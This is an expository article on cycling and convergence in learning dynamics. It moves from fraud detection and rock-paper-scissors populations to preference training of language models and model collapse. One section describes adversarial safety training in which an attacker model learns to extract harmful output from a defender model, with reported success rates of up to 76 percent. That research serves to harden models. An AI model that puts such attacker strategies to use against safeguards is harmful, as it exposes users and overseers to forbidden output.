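A developer controls both learners when training a GAN or training a language model against copies of itself, but a bank cannot make fraudsters extrapolate. In the xy game, optimistic steps by the filter alone roughly cancel the outward spiral, leaving growth of about half a percent per 100 steps. If the filter extrapolates twice as far, treating a fall from 60 to 55 percent as if the share were already 45, the distance shrinks to about 0.6 in 100 steps. Penalizing the filter alone by (c/2)y² also works. With small simultaneous steps of size h, play then settles whenever c exceeds h. One side can therefore damp the rotation, provided the other side behaves as the model assumes.

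Real fraud is also not exactly zero-sum, because a bank that pays for refunds and investigations may lose far more than the criminal gains. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that recurrence persists if a zero-sum game is changed only by rescaling each side's payoffs or shifting them by a constant. It also holds in harmonic games, where, at every outcome, the gains and losses players could get by changing their own choices cancel out when added with fixed weights. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) proves this for multiplicative weights, and *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) proves it for regularized learning in general.

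Other departures from zero-sum change the outcome, so knowing that two sides are opponents is not enough to predict whether they will settle. Suppose the bank pays an extra cost of 0.05y² when its checks are lopsided, perhaps because one team has to work overtime. In continuous time, the circle then shrinks by about 27 percent per turn. If fraudsters instead get better at whichever tactic they use most, which gives them an extra gain of 0.05x², the circle grows by about 37 percent per turn.

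The remedies can fail when the steps are too large. On xy, extragradient steps stop converging at a step size of 1 and optimistic steps at about 0.58. If both sides instead switch completely to their best reply each round, they jump between extremes, as in the car park.

Noise is harder to avoid, since a bank estimates fraud from a limited number of cases, some of them mislabelled. Suppose each side measures its slope with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. With alternating steps of 0.1, the expected squared distance from equilibrium roughly doubles over 5,000 steps, from 1 to about 2. With the penalties in the table, this squared distance levels off, but play still ends up a typical distance of 0.14 from equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues likewise found in simulations that optimistic steps remained stable when each noisy slope was estimated from a large enough batch of data.

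*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) proved that when continuous regularized learning in harmonic games is subject to random shocks, even slight noise stops play from returning regularly to earlier states and pushes it outwards on average. Every player eventually comes close to using a single option, but the players never settle permanently on any option or group of options. A noisy fraud loop without damping would therefore tend to stay with one tactic for long spells and switch at irregular times.

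*Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) proved that continuous learning remains recurrent when payoffs vary periodically around a fixed equilibrium, but that average play may miss the equilibrium. For example, suppose play moves through half of the circle in one busy month because stakes are high, then takes three quiet months to complete the other half. At a distance of 0.6 from the equilibrium, the filter could direct an average of about 40 percent of its checks at small payments, although the equilibrium is always 50 percent. If the payoffs are not periodic, or the equilibrium moves, recurrence can fail as well.

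New tactics change the game more radically. Suppose fraudsters discover a third tactic that the filter never checks. The old equilibrium no longer holds, because fraudsters who switch to the new tactic escape every time. Even a random mixture of all the bank's earlier filters would catch none of the new fraud, however well it had balanced the old tactics. Once the bank has learned to check all three, the new equilibrium spreads the checks evenly, so they match the fraudsters' tactic only a third of the time instead of half.

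## Rock-paper-scissors competition in evolving populations

The bank and the fraudsters each adjusted their strategy on purpose. A population can also cycle when nobody in it plans anything, simply because successful types become more common. Biologists describe this with the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. If x_i is the share of type i, f_i its average payoff against the current population, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population, then

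$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

A type grows when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. A type whose share is zero stays at zero.

Consider an invented online strategy game with three tactics. Attacking early beats expanding, expanding beats defending, and defending beats attacking early. A win earns w points, a defeat costs l points, and a match between two players with the same tactic earns nothing. If a, d and e are the shares of attackers, defenders and expanders, the average payoffs are

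$$f_a=we-ld,\qquad f_d=wa-le,\qquad f_e=wd-la$$

The only mix in which all three tactics survive and score equally is an even split. To see whether the population approaches it, follow the product of the three shares. The product is largest at the even split and zero when a tactic is missing. The replicator equation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(ade)=\frac{w-l}{2}\,\big[(a-d)^2+(d-e)^2+(e-a)^2\big]$$

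The bracket is positive everywhere except at the even split, so the sign of w − l decides what happens.

If a win adds more to a strategy's payoff than a loss subtracts, the product of the three strategies' shares keeps rising and the population spirals inward to an even split. When a win adds w = 2 and a loss subtracts l = 1, a small deviation from the even split shrinks by about 70 percent with each full turn of the spiral.

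If w and l are equal, the product never changes and the population moves around a closed orbit. Starting from shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, each tactic's share swings between about 18 and 52 percent forever. This is the zero-sum case, an example of the recurrence that Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved. The closed orbit requires w and l to be exactly equal and the population to be infinite. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that chance events push a finite population outwards on average.

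If a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, the product of the three tactics' shares of the population keeps falling. The population spirals outwards and passes ever closer to the three states in which everyone uses the same tactic.

### Quiet periods that keep getting longer

In this example, w = 1 and l = 2, with time measured in weeks. While almost everyone attacks, defenders win nearly all their matches, so their share grows at rate w, and expanders lose nearly all of theirs, so their share shrinks at rate l. After T weeks, the expanders' share has fallen by a factor of e^(lT). Once defence has taken over, expanders start to win, but their share grows back only at rate w, so they need about lT/w weeks to recover. Each tactic therefore dominates for l/w times as long as the one before, or twice as long here.

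The table follows this rule from a first stay of five weeks and ignores the short time that the switches take.

| Dominant tactic | Length of stay in weeks | Smallest share when the stay ends | Percentage of all time so far: attack, defence, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 100, 0, 0 |
| Defence | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 33, 67, 0 |
| Expansion | 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 14, 29, 57 |
| Attack | 40 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 60, 13, 27 |
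| Defence | 80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 29, 58, 13 |
| Expansion | 160 | 1 × 10⁻¹³⁹ | 14, 29, 57 |

*Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern in a related model of three competing species. The system stays near each single-species state for a long time and moves between these states comparatively quickly.

A long quiet period is therefore not evidence of stability. During the 40-week stay, defenders make up less than a millionth of the population for the first 26 weeks. They then take another 11 or 12 weeks to reach 10 percent, but only three to go from 10 to 90 percent. An ordinary chart of the shares would look flat until shortly before the switch, but on a logarithmic scale the defenders' share would rise in a straight line the whole time.

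The average over time does not settle either. In the earlier zero-sum games, the average approached the equilibrium while play kept circling. Here the latest stay always takes up about half of the time so far, so the average keeps moving towards whichever tactic is dominant. In the table, it ends up moving around a triangle whose corners are the three rotations of 57, 29 and 14 percent. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) states this result for unequal payoffs too. Saburov (2022), in *Stable and Historic Behavior in Replicator Equations Generated by Similar-Order Preserving Mappings*, describes a class of replicator equations in which even the average of the averages never settles.

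Measuring regret would not reveal the problem. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of a tactic's share rises by exactly the tactic's accumulated advantage over the population average. No share can exceed 1, so the accumulated advantage of a tactic that started at one third can never exceed ln 3, or about 1.1 points. Regret per week therefore shrinks to zero, even though neither the latest mix nor the average mix converges. The argument that low regret brings the averages to equilibrium assumes a zero-sum game, and this game is zero-sum only when w equals l.

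The table also contains shares too small for any real population. With a million players, an attacker share of 2 × 10⁻⁹ is less than one player, so the last attacker has left before the second stay ends. Expanders then replace the defenders, and nobody remains who can beat them. *A trio of heteroclinic bifurcations arising from a model of spatially-extended Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2019) describes how, once chance removes one type, the type it used to beat eventually takes over.

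A little random switching between types prevents both the collapse and the ever longer stays. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) shows that a low mutation rate replaces the lengthening cycle with a regular one. In the invented game, if each tactic always kept at least 1 percent of players, the next tactic would take only about four weeks to grow from 1 percent to half of the population. The population would still cycle, but an observer would see every phase within a few months.

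### Lizards and bacteria

Side-blotched lizards in California play a version of rock-paper-scissors. Males with orange throats are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Males with blue throats hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Males with yellow throats look like females, hold no territory and mate by stealth. Orange males take females from blue ones, yellow males sneak past orange ones, and blue males keep yellow ones away.

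Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, followed the lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. They marked every adult, mapped home ranges from daily sightings (62 to 127 males a year from 1991 on), and estimated each male's success from the females whose ranges overlapped his. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The effects of neighbours fitted the rock-paper-scissors cycle. In 1992, for example, each orange neighbour reduced the number of females to which a blue male had sole access by 0.11 on average, and increased the number for a yellow male by 0.23. Throat colour is strongly heritable, as the replicator equation requires. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors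 game*, have since identified its genetic basis.

Six years contain only one turn of the cycle, too few to tell a lasting cycle from an inward spiral that something keeps disturbing. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) used a record of the same population up to 2013 and three experimental populations, which biologists had started in 1999 with a different colour most common in each. Fitting the replicator equation to all four populations again showed that the colours beat each other in a circle. It also showed that every colour does worst when it is common, which pulls the population strongly towards a stable mix. Under average conditions, even a very lopsided population would reach that mix, about 38 percent orange, 40 percent blue and 22 percent yellow, within five to eight years.

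The real populations keep changing because hot summers and changes in population density shift the stable mix from year to year. The weather also explains why the four populations were moving in step within ten generations, although three of them had started far apart. So the best-known cycle of this kind in nature probably spirals inward, with outside shocks restarting it. Without the weather records and the experimental populations, researchers could easily have read the colour counts as evidence of a self-sustaining cycle.

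In 2002, biologists also set up a rock-paper-scissors game in the laboratory with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produced a poison it was immune to, one was sensitive to the poison, and one was resistant. The poison-producing strain killed the sensitive one. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrew the poison-producing one, because making the poison slows growth even more.

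The biologists grew the three strains together in three ways, with three repetitions each, and moved a sample to fresh food every day for a week, or about 66 generations. On still plates, where a velvet cloth carried the pattern of colonies to the next plate, all three strains stayed abundant, and patches of one strain advanced into patches of another. In shaken flasks, the sensitive and poisonous strains fell below the detection limit and only the resistant strain was left. The same happened on plates when the biologists pressed each one onto the cloth several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern. So mixing, rather than growth in liquid, ended the coexistence.

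In the accompanying simulation, the poisonous strain of a mixed population quickly wiped out the sensitive one and was then outcompeted by the resistant one. Local patches prevent this because a strain that is losing in one place can be winning in another. The experiment ended after a week because new resistant mutants were appearing among the sensitive bacteria, so it does not show how long the three strains would have coexisted.

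### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The replicator equation is only one way to learn, and in the invented game a better one is easy to find: move straight to the even split. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, asked whether every game has some rule that leads to its Nash equilibria. They considered rules that determine the players' next strategies from their current ones, continuously and without randomness or memory, and that never move players away from an equilibrium. They count such a rule as convergent only if it has a progress score with three properties:

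- The score varies continuously with the players' strategies.
- It falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium.
- It is the same at any two equilibria that a path of equilibria connects.

The theorem's proof uses a game with two players and three options each for which no such rule exists, whether time runs continuously or in steps. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop with six sides. A rubber band lying along the loop could shrink to a single point within the space of all strategies, because that space has no holes. If the learning rule were convergent, applying it to every stage of the shrinking for some fixed time would bring every stage inside a thin tube around the loop. The band in its original position would not move, because the rule does not move equilibria. The band could then shrink to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible because it runs around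 the tube's hole.

Milionis and colleagues informally summarise the result as "every rule fails from some starting points". Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) make clear in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the theorem proves less than this. The rule "pick one equilibrium and go straight to it" reaches equilibrium from every start in every game. It fails the strict definition because players who start right next to another equilibrium on the loop have to leave the loop and cross to the chosen one. The score would have to fall along the way but be equal at both ends, which is impossible.

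The theorem also depends on a coincidence in the payoffs that almost any small change to them would remove. Without such coincidences, a convergent rule always exists. The theorem doesn't cover random rules either. A rule that jumps to random strategies eventually gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long.

Aiming for approximate equilibria does not always avoid the problem. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the work, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues calculated that the problem persists in their game when players accept strategies that score up to about 0.09 less than their best reply, with payoffs between 0 and 1. If that tolerance is small enough, the problem also persists under small changes to the payoffs. But this version of the theorem assumes that the rule stops at every approximate equilibrium.

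For real learners, computation is probably the bigger obstacle. Going straight to an equilibrium requires knowing where it is, and finding one is PPAD-complete. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule with quickly computable steps converges in every game, unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy. They have proved the weaker result that if a rule's steps and progress score were both quick to compute, two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different would be the same. Developers therefore have little reason to expect a general-purpose gauge that shows, for any game, whether their learners are getting closer to equilibrium.

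### When model versions behave like competing types

The replicator equation can describe imitation as well as genetic inheritance. Suppose players of the strategy game occasionally compare results with another player chosen at random, and copy that player's tactic with a probability proportional to how much better it does. The net flow from tactic j to tactic i is then proportional to x_i x_j (f_i − f_j), and summing over all j gives the replicator equation. User strategies can spread this way when people mostly learn from each other and can see whose strategy works.

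Model versions can follow the same equation if a company runs several at once and keeps moving traffic towards the ones that do better. Since the replicator equation is a form of regularized learning, a program that reweights versions by their past results can follow it without copying any of them. The three regimes also require that the versions affect each other's results, as trading programs do, and that they beat each other in a circle. Researchers already use such populations to evaluate AI agents. *α-Rank* simulates populations in which one strategy occasionally replaces another, and measures how much time they spend in each state.

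The comparison with evolving populations fails for a company that replaces its only model at every retraining. A model fine-tuned from its predecessor inherits its weights, but with only one model at a time, there are no competing types whose shares could grow or shrink. If each new version is the best reply to the last, the company's models cycle from attack to defence to expansion and back to attack, spending one round on each. The time spent on each tactic does not lengthen, because the winning tactic does not have to grow from a tiny share of a population.

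Extinction is also less permanent for software. A lizard colour that disappears from an isolated outcrop is gone, but a company can restore an archived model to all its users in a day, and a player can read about a forgotten tactic. This makes a collapse to one type easier to reverse, but it also means that a version with no users can return.

Finally, the single equation assumes that all types meet each other in one well-mixed population. Describing model versions on one side and user strategies on the other takes two linked equations. *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) studies these equations for the case where each side has its own three options. A single worldwide release is closer to the shaken flask, while a product released separately in different countries may be closer to the still plates, with different versions ahead in different places.

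## Language models trained on preferences that go in circles

The rock-paper-scissors pattern can also arise when developers train a language model to give the answers people prefer. This training usually starts with raters seeing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. Suppose three raters rank three answers as follows.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
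| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every rater is consistent, but the majority's preferences go in a circle. This is the Condorcet paradox.

If a developer trains each version of a model to beat the last one by majority vote, the first version might answer A, the next C, the next B, and the one after that A again. Each version wins two thirds of the votes against its predecessor, so every release looks like an improvement.

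The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, avoids this circle by ignoring it. It gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that raters prefer y to y′ with probability

$$\mathcal{P}(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

For A to beat B two thirds of the time, A's score must be 0.69 higher than B's. If B beats C and C beats A at the same rate, A would have to score 2.08 higher than itself, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Training on these scores can settle, but the scores don't show which answer beats which.

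*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such circles are almost unavoidable when there are many possible answers. With at least three raters and under either of two models of how their preferences vary, the chance that there is no circle among n answers shrinks exponentially as n grows. However, a circle among bad answers does no harm if one answer beats all the others, because training can settle on that answer.

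Replacing the raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes both pooled human judgments and AI judges as "routinely intransitive", meaning that their preferences often fail to form a ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one language model can behave like a divided group because its choices may mix several orderings, each consistent by itself.

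### Preference training as a game

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without scores. It treats training as a game between two policies, where a policy is a model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer the rater prefers wins. If 𝒫(π ≻ π′) is the probability that π wins against π′, the goal is

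$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$$

The two win rates always add up to one, so one policy can gain only if the other loses, as with the bank and the fraudsters. The equilibrium policy π* wins at least half the time against every rival. In the example, it gives each answer with probability one third. A single language model can do this because it already draws its answers at random.

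Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that in ordinary self-play, where a model trains against itself, only the average of all its versions settles, as with the bank and the fraudsters. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) explain in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that to use that average, a developer would have to store and run every past version of the language model.

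This kind of self-play usually happens before deployment and uses a fixed model of the raters' preferences. It becomes part of a retraining loop when the developer collects new comparisons from each released version.

### What a penalty costs

Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, typically the one they started from. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With this penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

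$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathcal{P}(y\,\succ\,\pi)/\beta}$$

An answer therefore becomes more likely the more often it beats the model's own answers, but its final probability also depends on its starting probability. A large β keeps the model close to the reference.

Suppose the reference model answers A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each. An opponent that always answered C would win 61.7 percent of votes against it. The table shows how self-play with a step size of 1 changes the latest version.

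| β | Final shares of A, B and C, in percent | Best rival's win rate | Steps to halve the remaining distance, near the end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, the swings grow | – | – |
| 0.01 | 34, 29, 37 | 50.8% | about 130 |
| 0.1 | 63, 7, 30 | 59.4% | about 7 |

The stronger penalty makes training settle almost twenty times as fast. However, the resulting model still answers A most of the time, even though two of the three raters prefer C to A.

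A weak penalty (a small β) can increase losses as well as slow training. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that the losses of a standard iterative method can grow exponentially with 1/β, because its updates may not explore enough alternative answers. To illustrate exponential growth, e^(1/β) is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 2.7 × 10^43 at β = 0.01. They address the problem by adding deliberate exploration.

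### Moving the anchor

Magnetic Preference Optimization keeps the strong penalty but regularly replaces the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. Wang and colleagues prove that if training reaches the penalised equilibrium before each replacement, every replacement brings the reference model closer to the equilibrium of the original game. The next table applies this method to the example with β = 0.1.

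| Anchor moves | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Best rival answer and its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | C, 61.7% |
| 1 | 63% | 7% | 30% | C, 59.4% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% | 54% | C, 54.3% |
| 3 | 21% | 21% | 58% | B, 56.2% |
| 4 | 18% | 35% | 46% | B, 54.6% |
| 5 | 23% | 44% | 34% | B, 51.8% |
| 6 | 30% | 43% | 27% | A, 52.6% |

The KL divergence between the equilibrium and the model shrinks by at least 30 percent with every move. But the model still circles the equilibrium as it approaches, favouring first A, then C, then B. A full circle takes about eight moves. The best rival's win rate rises twice along the way, so a developer who tracked only that number might conclude after the third move that training had started to fail.

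Moving the anchor also weakens the original purpose of the penalty, which was to keep the model close to one that the developer already trusted. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore use two anchors. One is the fixed reference model. The other is a slowly updated copy of the model in training, whose weights move a small fraction κ of the way towards the current ones at each step:

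$$\theta^{\text{copy}}\leftarrow(1-\kappa)\,\theta^{\text{copy}}+\kappa\,\theta$$

Their convergence proof for plain self-play needs β to be large enough. An idealised version of the second anchor, which stays fixed while training solves each penalised game, removes that requirement. This anchor helps training settle but doesn't change where it settles, so in the example with β = 0.1 the model would still end at 63, 7 and 30 percent.

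### Four methods compared

EGPO keeps the anchor fixed and takes the extragradient steps that damped the rotation between the bank and the fraudsters. Zhou and colleagues prove that, without noise, each update multiplies the latest version's KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ, where η is the step size. Noisy comparisons leave some error, and the bound on it grows as β gets smaller. If the reference is uniform, a developer can also get close to the original equilibrium by choosing a small enough β. With three answers, β would have to be about 0.0046 to guarantee that no rival wins more than 51 percent of comparisons.

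The proof limits the step size to about 1/(2n) for n possible answers. With a million answers and β = 0.1, it guarantees only that the divergence halves about every 14 million updates. A language model has far more possible answers than that, but it learns about many of them at once, while the theorem assumes a separate parameter for each answer. The guarantee is therefore a poor guide to how long real training takes.

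*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) omits the penalty and uses optimistic multiplicative weights, a version of self-play with the optimistic steps described earlier. Play may oscillate at first, but the latest version of the model then approaches the original equilibrium at a geometric rate. The initial period can be long because an answer that has become very rare takes time to regain probability, as with the rare tactics in the strategy game.

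The theorem assumes that some equilibrium uses every possible answer. This holds for A, B and C, but fails if the list also includes a gibberish answer that loses to all three. The assumption is more plausible for a short list of good answers than for everything a language model could write.

| Method | Main assumption | What the latest version converges to | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic Preference Optimization, Wang and colleagues | Training nearly solves each penalised game before the anchor moves | Original equilibrium, with no stated rate for the anchor moves | Gemma-2B: 79.5% wins and 9.6% losses against the starting model after three rounds |
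| EGPO, Zhou and colleagues | A separate parameter for each answer | Penalised equilibrium at a geometric rate, or close to the original one if β is small | Gemma-2-2B: 76.9–77.4% wins against the starting model |
| Proximal point, Tiapkin and colleagues | Regularity conditions on how parameters affect answers | Penalised equilibrium, with high probability | Gemma-3-4B: 94.3% wins against the starting model |
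| Optimistic multiplicative weights, Chen and colleagues | Some equilibrium uses every answer | Original equilibrium, at a geometric rate after an initial period | Simulated games with 10 or 100 answers, no language model |

The win rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments used different models, prompts and judges. Results were closer when methods were compared directly. EGPO's best versions won 50.6 to 53.1 percent of comparisons against the best versions of Magnetic Preference Optimization. The proximal method won 53.4 percent against Online DPO and 56.3 percent against Online IPO, two simpler ways of training on fresh comparisons. In the proximal method's tests, Tiapkin and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and discarded the roughly 40 percent of cases in which the verdict changed with the order.

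Each new method also outperformed the alternatives in its own paper. Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO out of their language-model test because they estimated that its existing code would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. In their test with small neural networks, EGPO's trial steps were not enough to stabilise training. Chen and colleagues report that Magnetic Preference Optimization failed to converge on their simulated games, but suggest their limit of ten training steps per subproblem may be the reason. On the same games, methods with a fixed penalty stalled short of the original equilibrium, at a distance that depended on β.

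The language-model experiments are better evidence that these methods improve a model than that they stop it from cycling. Wang and colleagues chose safety for their main test because it is a single, well-defined dimension, which makes circular preferences less likely. A separate model scored how unsafe the answers were, with lower scores being safer. The score fell from 6.37 at the start to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after the three rounds. The model did worse with a fixed anchor, as the theory predicts, but this does not show that the preferences were circular.

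Zhou and colleagues report non-transitive behaviour in their judge, which was a language model. Magnetic Preference Optimization beat an older method, Nash-MD, in direct comparisons, but it won only 70.2 to 71.9 percent of its comparisons with the starting model, while Nash-MD won about 73 percent. No single score per model can reproduce such win rates exactly. Still, the published results put the starting model and the models from all six methods in one consistent order, with no circle.

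### Training attackers against defenders

In adversarial safety training, an attacker model learns to get harmful or forbidden behaviour out of a separate defender model, which learns to resist. This training could go in a circle if the defender loses its resistance to old attacks while learning to stop new ones.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker and then the defender in each of three rounds. They tested every defender on the same five families of attack, none of them used in training, and scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The mean score fell from 0.479 before training to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after the three rounds. The attacker got past the defender more often each round, in 51, 62 and 76 percent of attempts, but the answers it obtained became less convincing and less specific.

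Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret the shrinking improvements (0.207, 0.110 and 0.047) as a sign that the contest is converging. That is reasonable, but improvements also shrink as a cycle approaches a turning point. In the example with the moving anchor, the best rival's win rate fell for two moves and rose on the third, less than halfway through the first cycle.

The averages could also hide a weakness. On one of the ten combinations of attack family and dataset, the third defender scored 0.104, worse than the untrained model's 0.040. The test attacks also stayed the same, so the scores do not show whether the third defender still resists what the first attacker had learned, and Markasserithodi and colleagues report no test of this.

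OpenAI has run this kind of training on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained attacker and defender at the same time and called the process "healthy and stable" in controlled experiments. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to stop a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another, but the defender's resistance in separate tests rose almost steadily. The attacker's success rate can therefore swing during training while the defender makes lasting progress.

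They also tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, whereas in a rock-paper-scissors cycle they would beat the current defender but lose to some older ones. This is stronger evidence against cycling than a falling score, though it is better evidence of what the attackers retained than of what the defenders did.

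For the full-scale attacker, Wallace and colleagues used a varied population of defenders, including OpenAI's earlier models. They did this to get more varied attacks, since attackers trained against a single defender often narrowed to a few strategies. Although stability wasn't their aim, a population may also make cycling less likely, because continued training against old defenders rewards an attacker for keeping the strategies that work on them. The same would hold for a defender that continues to train against old attackers.

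Without such opponents, an old weakness can return long after the training curves have levelled off. Once attackers abandon a strategy, training no longer rewards the defender for resisting it, and that resistance may fade over many versions. The curves would not show the loss until an attacker tried the strategy again.

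## Language models retrained on text they helped to write

Preference training can cycle because preferences themselves can be circular. Most of a language model's training is simpler, since the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Some of that text now comes from earlier models. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that GPT-3.5, for example, learned partly from web text that people had produced with GPT-3. Models retrained in this way can settle, get worse or improve, but there is little evidence so far that they cycle.

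Hardt analyses a simple version. A share s of each new training set comes from the previous model, and the rest comes from a fixed human source. In any given context, let P_t be the probabilities that version t assigns to the possible next words, and let P* be their frequencies in human text. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training text. The next version is therefore

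$$P_{t+1}=(1-s)\,P^*+s\,P_t$$

and subtracting P* from both sides gives

$$P_{t+1}-P^*=s\,(P_t-P^*)$$

Suppose people use the word "delve" 10 times per million words, the first model uses it 100 times, and s is 0.9. The first four versions of the model then use it 100, 91, 82.9 and 75.6 times. After 22 retrainings the rate is 18.9, so less than a tenth of the original gap between the model and people remains.

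The gap still closes if the human share shrinks towards zero as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap never closes. Hardt proves that the gap closes exactly when the human shares add up to infinity or some round uses only human text.

Developers rarely throw old text away, and keeping it makes the loop much slower. The current model already matches the whole pool of text, so adding more of its own output changes nothing, and each new batch of human text is a smaller share of the pool than the last. After t rounds, the gap is roughly proportional to t^(−(1−s)). The table shows how many rounds the gap takes to fall below a tenth if each round adds as much text as the pool held at the start.

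| Share of new text from the model | Training on the newest text only | Training on all text so far |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | about 130 |
| 90% | 22 | about 15 billion |
| 99% | 230 | about 10¹⁰⁰ |

A long memory steadied the car park app, but here it mainly preserves the first model's errors.

Copying cannot produce swings in this model, because the share s plays the role of the feedback coefficient b, and a share of text cannot be negative. If the first model overuses a word, each later model overuses it by less, but none uses it less often than humans do.

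### What limited data change

A model that trains only on its predecessor's output drifts when data is limited, but would never change if data were unlimited. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) first described this degradation, which they called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

Rare text is especially likely to be lost. If a phrase makes up one in 10,000 examples, a sample of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none. A model that estimates probabilities by counting examples then gives the phrase a probability of zero, and no later sample from the model can bring it back. In Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*, AI researcher Leqi Liu gives the example of a model that becomes very good at describing furry cats but loses information about hairless ones.

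Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculated how these errors build up in a model that counts next words. Let R_t be the expected squared distance between version t's probabilities and the human ones. If every version trains on n new examples, then

$$R_t=R_0+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)s^2R_{t-1}$$

where R_0 is the error of a model trained on n human examples. Each retraining adds R_0 of new error and keeps a fraction of about s² of the old. With s = 0.9, the error levels off at about 5.3 times R_0. With s = 1, it rises by about R_0 per round at first and eventually approaches n times R_0, which is the expected error once the model predicts a single word in each context. If the training sets keep growing without limit and the human share stays above some fixed level, the error goes to zero.

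*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies the case where developers keep all old data and cannot tell which examples a model generated. Its model estimates the mean and spread of bell-shaped data. The expected squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its starting value, even without any new human data, and it goes to zero with any fixed share of human data, however small.

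That can take a very long time. As long as models generate less than half of the new data, the error falls as fast as it would with only human data, up to a constant factor. At 90 percent, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99 percent it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. In one of Turgeman and Tirer's examples with 90 percent generated data, the error rose by a quarter before falling. Someone who tested only the first few versions could have mistaken this for the start of a collapse.

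Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures. When every round included some real pictures, image quality was always better than at the start. Without real pictures, quality never improved, but it did not keep getting worse. When the share of generated pictures was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that their simple training method may be the reason.

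Whether filtering out generated text helps depends on what other data the developer keeps. If the developer keeps all old data, Turgeman and Tirer find that with a million examples and 90 to 95 percent generated data, perfect detection can improve accuracy as much as having about a thousand times as many useful examples. But in Bakshi and Chakraborty's setting, where each version sees only new text, a perfect filter at s = 0.9 would leave a tenth of the examples and raise the error from 5.3 to 10 times R_0. The generated text is useful there because it contains some of what earlier versions learned from human text that the developer has since discarded.

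### When people choose what is kept

People publish only some of what a model writes, which adds a selection pressure that plain copying lacks. If they keep 60 percent of a model's short answers and 30 percent of its long ones, the odds of a short answer double with every retraining. Starting from an even split, the share of short answers rises to 67, 80 and then 89 percent over three retrainings. This is the discrete-time replicator equation, with the chance of being kept as the payoff. As long as those chances stay fixed, the type of answer kept most often takes over and the mix does not cycle.

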